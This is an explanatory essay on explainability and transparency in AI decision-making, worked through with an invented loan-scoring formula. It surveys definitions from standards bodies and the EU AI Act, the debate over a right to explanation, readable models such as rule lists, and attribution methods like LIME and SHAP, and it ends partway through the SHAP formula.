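# Explainability, transparency and the human in the loop in AI decision-making

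## What do explainability and transparency mean?

Organisations claim explainability and transparency for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use to make or support decisions about people, from loans to medical treatment. Roughly, a system is transparent if people can get information about it, and explainable if somebody can account for its results in terms that another person understands. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt lists transparency among the principles that companies, governments and civil society groups most often include in their AI ethics frameworks. Organisations usually also promise a human in the loop, which means that a person has to contribute something before the process can produce a decision.

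An invented loan decision helps to pin the terms down. A lender scores every application with this formula:

score = 200 + 5 × income + 10 × years in current job − 60 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the lender approves any application that scores 400 or more. One applicant earns 38,000 euros, has spent 3 years in the same job and has missed 1 payment. The score is 200 + 190 + 30 − 60 = 360, so the lender refuses the loan. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic can check this and see that the missed payment took 60 points off the score, which left the applicant 40 points short of approval.

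Real credit models can look similar. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. The factors include debt ratio and the number of late payments. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

### Why people cannot read some models

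A machine-learned model is a calculation whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has set by working through examples. The programmer chooses the general form of the calculation, supplies records of past loans and how they ended, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the scores fit those outcomes as closely as it can make them. The programmer does not decide, for example, that a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points. If the lender's formula was made this way, training set its four parameters, three of which apply to things with everyday names, such as missed payments.

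A neural network may have millions of parameters or far more. It combines the inputs through many layers of arithmetic, so the effect of a missed payment on the score can depend on income, time in the job and thousands of unnamed intermediate quantities. A person doing one multiplication a second would need eleven and a half days of nonstop work to do a million of them, and would end up with the score but not the reason for it. In TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define intrinsic interpretability as a property of models that hold their criteria and decision process in an intelligible form, and add that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible.

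Size is only one source of opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three, which is useful because each needs a different remedy.

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state hides the model on purpose, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. The worry about gaming has some substance: Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay.
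- **Lack of technical literacy.** Most people cannot read code, and some applicants would struggle even with the lender's formula. Here the remedy is teaching, plain language, or an adviser who can read the material on the applicant's behalf.
- **The scale and form of the model.** The engineers who built a large network cannot follow it either, so neither publication nor education will do. What might help is a simpler model, or a separate method that produces an account of the output. Otherwise the organisation can decide not to use such a model for that purpose.

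Publishing every parameter of a ten-million-parameter credit model would therefore end the secrecy but leave the applicant as puzzled as before. People commonly use "black box" for both problems, but ISO/IEC split the term in two. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a closed box. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, no matter who has access to it. The lender's formula, kept on a private server, would be closed but not opaque.

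### Three words and their official meanings

The main terms can have distinct meanings. Transparency is the availability of information about how a system's makers built it, how an organisation uses it and what it produced. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Explainability is the ability to give a particular person an understandable account of how or why an output came about. The lender's formula is highly interpretable even if nobody outside the company sees it, but it adds to transparency only once the lender shows it to somebody. Explainability also depends on the audience. A calculation that satisfies a loan officer may mean little to the applicant, who wants a sentence about the missed payment.

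Official documents draw these distinctions differently, and they do not agree with each other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. In NIST's summary, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

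The European Union's AI Act ties transparency to the needs of the deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. High-risk systems are subject to special duties because of what people use them for. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires their operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty starts to apply in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Recital 72 adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Recital 27, quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, uses a broader meaning of transparency that includes traceability, explainability and telling people that they are dealing with AI.

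ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines transparency as the communication of appropriate information about a system to the relevant stakeholders. Explainability enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. According to the specification, terminology in the field is inconsistent, and some people use "interpretability" to mean explainability. TS 6254 does not distinguish between the two terms.

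| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Information about the system and its outputs is available; "what happened" | Meaning of the output in view of the system's purpose; "why" | Representation of the system's mechanisms; "how" |
| EU AI Act | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately; Recital 27 adds traceability, explainability and notice | Something deployers must be able to do with an output | A part of transparency |
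| ISO/IEC | Appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | Same concept as explainability | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |

Definitions conflict most plainly over whether explainability answers "how" or "why". Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* traces another common definition to an older ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, 22989, which defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that humans can understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) uses the same wording and says that explainability is meant to answer "why", the question NIST assigns to interpretability. A supplier who sells the lender an "explainable" scoring system has therefore promised an account of the mechanism (a weighted sum and a cut-off of 400) under NIST's definition, but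 an account of the reasons (the missed payment) under the ISO/IEC one. The supplier could easily provide both for such a small formula, but with a large network, someone may be able to name an influential factor without being able to describe the mechanism.

Definitions also differ on whether transparency requires anyone to understand the information. If the supplier hands over four hundred pages of accurate statistics that no loan officer can follow, the information is available, which is NIST's basic test. NIST adds, however, that "meaningful" transparency fits the information to the recipient's role or knowledge. Under Article 13 the supplier would fail, because the officers still cannot interpret a score. The ISO/IEC documents differ too. The 2022 vocabulary uses "made available", TS 6254 changed that to "communicated" in September 2025, and two months later ISO/IEC (2025) returned to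 "made available" in 12792, a separate standard on transparency. A formula in a public archive that no applicant has heard of has been made available, but arguably not communicated.

TS 6254 also defines "explanation" more broadly than many readers would expect. An explanation can express a rationale, which is the information the system based its decision on, or only a justification, which is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the process. If the lender's written policy also allowed it to refuse anyone with less than five years in a job, a letter citing the applicant's three years would justify the refusal, even though those years added 30 points to the score. That letter contains an explanation by the ISO/IEC definition, but most applicants would probably feel misled by it.

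### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Researchers are no more consistent in how they use the terms. Mittelstadt uses transparency to refer to how people design, test and govern a system, and expressly excludes how the model functions, whereas Lipton uses it to mean an understanding of how the model functions. In 2016, Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without specifying in what sense. Lipton therefore distinguished models that are transparent in themselves, at any of three levels, from those that can only be explained after the fact. Researchers still use these distinctions.

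A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could easily do this with the loan formula. Lipton admits that what counts as reasonable is subjective, and it can depend on whether one means a single case or the entire model. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may be too big to survey even though the path for any one applicant is only a dozen questions long.

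A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, such as ten points for every year in the job. If "years in current job" were replaced with "factor 17", a blend of forty statistics from the applicant's bank account, the score would be just as easy to calculate, but that input would no longer have an intuitive meaning. Lipton warns against relying too much even on weights that look meaningful. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether a model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The lender's ten points could similarly change if the training data also included the applicant's age.

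Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* to describe the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum like the lender's, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. When Lipton wrote, they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks, however well these performed in practice. Later authors use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be fully inspected, which is a property of the finished model rather than of its training.

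The shift in meaning affects the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If algorithmic transparency means an open path from input to output, a model that a person can work through by hand has it. In Lipton's sense, such a model may lack it, because a search procedure that nobody knows how to analyse can produce a short formula. A simulatable model may not be decomposable either, since a person can calculate the result of a formula containing "factor 17" without knowing what that factor represents.

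No family of models is therefore inherently interpretable. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models sometimes need heavily reworked inputs to approach the accuracy of neural networks, and they then lose decomposability. A lender who says "we use a simple linear model" has so far shown little about how transparent the model is.

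*Post-hoc explanation* is the alternative to a readable model. A separate method explains the output afterwards, using text, a picture, a simple approximation that holds near one case, or a set of similar examples ("this application resembles four earlier ones that ended in default"). This lets developers keep an accurate but opaque model. Lipton observes that human beings are interpretable only in this way, because people may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. Lipton also mentions admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that often concealed racial or gender discrimination, and cautions that a method tuned to satisfy its audience could likewise produce plausible but misleading explanations.

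### Explaining one decision and explaining a model

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model arrives at its outputs in general, and a local explanation describes how it arrived at a single output. In the lender's case, the formula and the cut-off together are a complete global explanation. A local explanation would be that the missed payment took off 60 points and the application fell 40 points short.

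Mittelstadt writes that a local explanation need not cover every step that led to the output, and that one critically influential input value may be enough. Global understanding is much harder to achieve. In the strict sense, where one person understands the entire logic of the model, it is currently possible only for fairly simple models. People can sometimes understand a larger model part by part, however, for instance by examining particular weights or branches.

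The two kinds of explanation are closer in the loan formula than they usually are. Because the formula is a sum, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same 60 points, and anyone who learns this from one refusal can apply it to the next. In a neural network, the same missed payment might lower one applicant's score by 60 points and another's by 5, depending on the rest of the file. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive and may look very different after a change to one pixel. An applicant who receives a correct local explanation from such a model learns about their own case, but perhaps very little about another applicant's.

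### Four objects of transparency

The word "transparent" also doesn't specify what the information is about. It could be about at least four things: whether an organisation uses AI, how people built and tested the system, how the model works, and why one decision came out as it did. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, notes that what people want to understand varies with the context. An applicant, an auditor and a loan officer will tend to want different kinds of information, and the lender could supply any one kind and withhold the rest.

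The refusal letter might give notice that AI is in use by including only the line "an automated system assessed your application". The applicant would then know whom or what to ask about, but not that there was a score or that it was 360. The AI Act has required notice of this general kind since 2 August 2026, but the duty, as the European Commission describes it, concerns people who interact directly with an AI system. Someone filling in an ordinary loan form may not be doing that.

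Even excellent information about how a system was built and tested could reach only the regulator. The lender might file a report on which past loans it used for training, how often approved borrowers defaulted, and whether the error rate differed between age groups, while the applicant might believe that a clerk had made the decision. ISO/IEC 12792 sorts such information into context, system, model and dataset levels, and accepts that some items, such as proprietary source code, are unsuitable for disclosure. A report could cover the dataset thoroughly and leave out the model's weights.

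The lender might instead publish the formula on its website under "our lending criteria", so that everyone can see how the model works. The lender could do this without mentioning that a computer applies the criteria, and without giving any evidence that 60 points is a sensible penalty or that anyone checked. The formula alone also doesn't show why this applicant was refused. The applicant can calculate a score of 360, but only from the figures they assume the lender had. If a credit bureau had wrongly reported two missed payments, the lender's score would have been 300.

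Finally, the letter could give only the reason: "We refused your application because of a missed payment. Without it we would have approved the loan." This is true, since the score would have been 420. It comes close to explaining the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 of the AI Act requires in certain high-risk cases. But that article also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure, which the letter does not mention. The applicant learns nothing about the weight of income or how the lender tested the model. The lender can write such a letter only if it has kept the inputs. Mittelstadt calls this traceability, since without the right records nobody can explain a decision after it has been made.

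## What makes an explanation good, and when is one needed?

How good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to do with it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the people who build a system with the people it makes decisions about. Builders ask whether the system works as intended and complies with equality law. Decision subjects ask whether their treatment is fair and what they could do differently next time. A reviewer, who checks an output and can change it, asks the narrower question of whether to follow that particular output.

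An auditor usually tests a general claim, for example that the lender makes no more mistakes about older applicants than about younger ones. Explaining a single refusal does little to help with that. A regulator wants to know whether the lender has met its legal duties, and who is responsible for the system if it hasn't. ICO guidance lists six types of explanation that cover most of these needs. Applicants will probably care most about the rationale for the decision and the data behind it. Responsibility explanations name the people who develop and manage the system and tell applicants whom to ask for a human review. Explanations of fairness, safety and performance, and impact suit auditors and regulators better.

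The invented lender could explain its refusal in at least three ways.

- To a developer: "Base 200, income +190, years in job +30, missed payments −60. Output 360, cut-off 400. The missed-payment count came from the credit bureau's file. Setting it to 0 gives 420 and reverses the decision."
- To the loan officer who reviews the refusal: "This application fell 40 points short because of one missed payment. The formula ignores how large the payment was, how late it came and why. Check the bureau's entry, and anything the applicant has told us about it, before you confirm."
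- To the applicant: "We refused your application because the credit bureau reports a missed payment. If the report is wrong, send us proof and we will assess you again. If it is right, you would qualify with an income of 46,000 euros, or after four more years in your present job, as long as nothing else changes."

All three accounts are true and rest on the same arithmetic, but they aren't interchangeable. Much of the officer's account covers things the formula leaves out. Strictly speaking, that part doesn't explain the model, but the officer probably needs it most, because a human check adds little if the officer only repeats the addition.

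### Why this rather than that?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other and identified four findings that most AI researchers had overlooked. One is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated.

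The applicant may be thinking of a colleague with the same income and time in the job who got the loan. If the colleague has never missed a payment, the applicant's missed payment explains the refusal. Or the comparison may be with a friend who also missed one payment and has three years in the job, but earns 50,000 euros. The friend scored 420, so the 12,000 euro difference in income is now the explanation. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal. An applicant might also ask why the lender refused the loan rather than offering a smaller one. The formula has no input for the size of the loan, so explaining the formula cannot answer that question, and the lender would have to explain its policy instead.

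Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases, without knowing every cause of either. This is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a network with millions of parameters.

Miller also found that people who ask for an explanation expect a selection of causes and rarely, if ever, the complete set. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal account comes with them. Explanation is also social, because the explainer adapts it to what they think the other person already believes. For example, a loan officer who knows that the applicant remembers paying on time would start with the date in the bureau's file.

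### Satisfying explanations and faithful ones

A faithful explanation reports what actually drove the output. Nothing in Miller's findings guarantees this, and some of them pull the other way.

Selecting which causes to mention is the milder problem. A clean payment record, a higher income or a longer time in the job would each have got the applicant the loan. A letter that mentions only the missed payment makes the applicant look unreliable, while one that mentions only income suggests that the lender prefers richer customers. Either letter would be faithful but incomplete. The model's arithmetic doesn't determine which cause to mention, so a lender can pick the one least embarrassing to itself.

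The demand for causes is harder to meet honestly. If the lender trained its formula on past loans, the 60-point penalty exists because borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often, but training did not establish why they did. The lender can faithfully say "People with your record default more often," but if Miller is right, that explanation won't satisfy people. "You have trouble managing your money" would satisfy more of them, but the lender has no evidence for it. In a large network, thousands of small influences may contribute to a decision, and any short list of causes will leave out much of what mattered.

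It seems best to check each possible statement against the model before choosing, from the true ones, those that answer the applicant's question, because an applicant who believes a false explanation may spend four years in the wrong job.

### Testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three kinds of evaluation, and surveys still use their scheme.

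*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation in the real task, with the people who normally do it. For a diagnostic system, according to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), the best test is to have doctors diagnose with its help and compare their performance to a reasonable baseline. The lender could give loan officers real applications, half of them with explanations, and count the good decisions. Only this kind of test shows directly whether explanations improve the work. But the lender would wait years to find out who repays, and would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The result might also not apply to another lender. Researchers often avoid the effort. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that studies of language-processing models rarely used this kind of evaluation.

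*Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task, and the participants need not be experts. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives three examples. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for a new case, and in counterfactual simulation, they work out what change would alter that output. For example, volunteers who had seen the lender's weights could predict approval for someone with an income of 45,000 euros, five years in the job and one missed payment, who scores 415. The prediction tasks have an advantage over the forced choice because answers can be checked against the model's output, which an appealing but false explanation won't help people predict. None of these tasks tests what a loan officer with forty files and a deadline will do.

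*Functionally grounded* evaluation replaces human participants with a formal measure, such as the length of an explanation or how closely it fits the model. One common check is to run an explanation method on a model that people can already read. For the lender's formula, the method should show that the missed payment lowered the score by 60 points, and if it shows 20, it has failed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the method may still go wrong on a large network where nobody knows the correct answer. A measure of length shows only that the explanation is short. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) recommends formal measures mainly for kinds of model that have already been tested with people.

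### The case for requiring explanations

Even a well-tested explanation costs money, and it may limit which models an organisation can use. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether organisations owe people an explanation at all.

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model for evaluating teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The right to explanation* that such opacity damages people's capacity for "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. People need these abilities most in institutions that they cannot realistically avoid and that have power over their life prospects.

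Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough without an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of it. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

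Vredenburgh therefore asks decision-makers to state their general rules, the reasons for them, and what people usually have to do to get the outcome they want. The lender would have to explain why it counts missed payments at all, a reason missing from the letter to the applicant above. It would not necessarily have to explain how it reached the individual refusal, although Vredenburgh allows that credit may call for more personal detail where people depend on it heavily. Vredenburgh also proposes free expert help, similar to a welfare caseworker's, because simple explanations may be too crude to use and detailed ones too hard to follow. General rules can be surprisingly useful. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method,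 people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

A related worry applies even to accurate and fair systems. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity undermines autonomy by hiding how people could affect the result. The applicant therefore has a reason to want the figure of 46,000 euros even if the refusal was correct.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, ask whether the rules themselves are justified. They distinguish inscrutable models, which nobody can fully grasp, from non-intuitive ones, whose rules people can read without seeing the reason for them. Suppose the lender replaced missed payments in its formula with a 60-point penalty for applying after midnight. The new formula would be easy to follow, but hardly anybody could say whether the penalty was defensible. According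 to Selbst and Barocas, people usually use intuition to judge a rule that has been described to them. This often won't work for machine learning, which is valuable partly because it finds patterns that defy intuition. They want explanations of how people developed the model as well as of the model itself. The lender would have to show which outcome it chose to predict, what it tried and why it kept the midnight rule.

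Intuition can also lead people to accept a rule too readily. A penalty for missed payments sounds so reasonable that few people would ask whether it should be 60 points or 20. Development records would help an auditor question the number, though somebody still has to decide whether the recorded reasons are good. In some cases the records may not be enough. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs need an explanation in terms of social structure. If missed payments are common in one district because its main employer pays wages late, neither the formula nor the lender's files will show this.

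Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. The loan example gives them some support. If the bureau wrongly reported two missed payments, a copy of the data would expose the error without any account of the scoring. But it would not expose a bad rule, such as one that counts payments the bank itself failed to process. How rare such cases are is partly an empirical question.

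In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They say explanations serve that interest only if they are true and people can check them independently. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, they argue that meeting both conditions makes the decisions less accurate. Legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases. The objection is stronger for choosing a head of research than for scoring a loan on three fixed factors. Lending becomes more open-ended when the lender lets a network find its own criteria in applicants' bank statements.

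### The case against

Aspirin relieved pain for most of a century before anybody knew how it worked. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is full of such treatments, and that it would be a mistake to hold AI to a higher standard. The reasoning, as Buijsman (2026) sets it out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, is that where knowledge of causes is poor, insisting on an explainable but less accurate system means missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Plausible explanations can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed the theory to be false.

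The argument is strong where someone has tested the system on the task it will do, the way drugs are tested in trials. Many systems outside medicine lack such evidence. The comparison with medicine is also weaker for loans, because doctor and patient normally want the same thing, whereas a lender may profit from a refusal that harms the applicant. Accuracy figures do little to reassure an applicant who has reason to doubt the lender's motives.

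Even in medicine, the choice between accuracy and explainability may be less stark than London suggests. According to Buijsman, studies have not found a clear inverse relation between the two, and Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions in the first place. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, adds that a formal trade-off between them does not by itself show that the underlying values conflict. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on the practical ground that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which would not help patients if clinicians did not use it.

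Buijsman's main reply is that London's argument concerns the accuracy of the AI system, while what matters to patients is the accuracy of the final decision. People make that decision using the system's advice, and experiments show that they ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. This establishes that an accurate system is not enough, but it is weaker support for the claim that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that most experiments with current explanation methods have found little or no improvement, and attributes this to the methods, which so far leave people no better at predicting what a system will do. That is plausible, but it means the case for explanation depends partly on better methods being developed.

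In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to holding AI systems to a higher standard of explanation than people. A UK House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can't give such explanations either. They argue that judges and loan officers rely on hunches, misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They conclude that AI systems should give the sort of reasons that people give, such as the main factors and their weights, and that nobody should routinely demand an account of their inner workings. Three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people do demand more transparency from algorithms than from human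 decision-makers.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles whether both should be held to the same standard. Human opacity is stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden processes may produce new forms of discrimination. Auditors would find these harder to detect than familiar prejudices, because they would not know where to look.

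Hill's reply works better against AI in general than against one lender's model. If the lender stops changing the model, an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with a single detail altered. A loan officer could not judge that many near-identical applications with an open mind. The argument of Zerilli and colleagues also depends on who the explanation is for. An applicant may need only the kind of reasons a person would give, but a developer looking for a fault needs to know about the model's inner workings, as an engineer would with any other machine.

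Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Krishnan thinks they would do better to pursue those ends directly. A model's reliability can justify relying on its output. A lender can look for discrimination by comparing approval rates and errors between groups, which requires the outcomes but no view inside the model.

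This is largely right for an auditor. Vredenburgh even agrees that statistical patterns often reveal unfair treatment better than the stated reasons for a single decision, and would use such patterns to trigger a demand for explanation. The approach is less useful to someone who accepts the facts in the file but disputes the reasoning. Buijsman argues that nothing can replace an explanation in this situation, because the applicant can't answer an argument without knowing what it was. A lender could approve every group in the country at the same rate and still penalise people for payments that its own bank had lost.

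### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman proposes a way to keep the opaque model and still explain the decision. At one health insurer, an AI system scores incoming claims and the company automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee evaluates the rest without AI assistance. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can give reasons, and people whose claims succeed have little to contest. In another example, a system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who can explain it using test results they understand. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system improves final outcomes even without such an arrangement, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. The arguments from autonomy and self-advocacy would still apply.

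Two other publications from 2025 also don't give a single answer for all AI. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, first distinguishes the types of output a system can have. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

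The lender could copy the insurer by approving every application that scores 400 or more and passing the others to an officer who doesn't see the score. The applicant with 360 points would then get a fresh assessment and, if the officer refused, the officer's own reasons. This would cost more than an automatic refusal. It would also work only if the officer assessed each application afresh, which is difficult when the officer receives only those the model did not approve.

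## How are a model's decisions explained, and are the explanations true to the model?

An officer who decides a case afresh can give their own reasons, but when a model decides, the lender has to get the explanation from the model. There are three main ways to do this. The lender can use a model that people can read, such as the loan formula. It can keep an opaque model and calculate how much each input contributed to the score, which is called feature attribution. Or it can look for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Only the readable model is certain to give a faithful explanation, because the explanation is the model itself. Attributions and counterfactuals are worked out afterwards (post-hoc), so somebody has to check them against the model.

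### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

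Even an explanation that predicts every output may misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race can therefore closely match the outputs of one that doesn't. ProPublica's model may still reveal unequal outcomes, but it does not faithfully describe how COMPAS produced them.

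One form of readable model is a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. A program called CORELS learned one from Florida court data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that its rates of correct predictions and false alarms are similar to the rule list's on data from the same Florida county.

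A *scoring system* adds up small whole numbers. In one that Rudin describes, a person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. With two further items, the total ranges from −1 (an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years) to 4 (a 95.3% risk). An algorithm learned both kinds of model from data, though they look as if a person had written them.

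An *additive model* also sums separate contributions, but each one can follow a curve. The first missed payment might lower the score by 60 points and the second by only 20, or income above 80,000 euros might add nothing. A loan officer can look at each curve separately and add up the contributions. The loan formula is an additive model in which all the curves are straight lines.

Short models can be harder to train than large ones. CORELS looks for the rule list with the smallest value of

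share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list could take impractically long, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists in advance, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

According to Rudin, choosing such a model often makes no significant difference to accuracy when the data are structured and the inputs have natural meanings. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again.

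A comparison in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) incidentally supports Rudin. The researchers trained four models on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. On a test set of 200 applicants, logistic regression classified 74% correctly, a neural network 70%, and two methods that combine many decision trees 75% and 69%. The gap between logistic regression and the neural network is only eight people and could be luck, but these results give a lender no reason to prefer the neural network.

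The usual reply is that small tables make simple models look better than they are. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, though she argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. The two positions are compatible. A lender with three meaningful inputs probably loses no accuracy by using a formula, while one that wants to learn from raw bank statements might. Rudin also says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She has worked on many, but this is one researcher's experience and not a survey.

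Other objections to readable models are commercial or practical. A company that charges for each prediction may lose its business if its model is three rules that anyone can copy. The documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Readable models also take more work from analysts who know the subject, and many organisations don't have such analysts. Rudin answers that a flawed model costs more than this work. Complex models that need many inputs are also more prone to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a form with 130 items, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

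Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage that it doesn't require settling the general dispute about accuracy first.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

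Organisations that keep an opaque model mostly use feature attribution to explain its decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the case's features to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most, and presents the weights in this sum as the explanation.

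Applied to the score in the loan example, LIME should find weights close to 5, 10 and −60. If LIME is given only the decision, the weights depend on how much somebody chooses to alter the copies. The applicant is 40 points short, so if the copies differ by only a few hundred euros or a few months, the model refuses them all and every weight is zero. Larger alterations would produce some approvals and therefore some non-zero weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

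Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the winnings of a team among its members. Here the inputs are the team and the score is what they win. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the values of a reference applicant. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

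where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. In other words, start with the reference applicant and switch the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. Note how much the output changes when it is input i's turn. Do this for every possible order and take the average.

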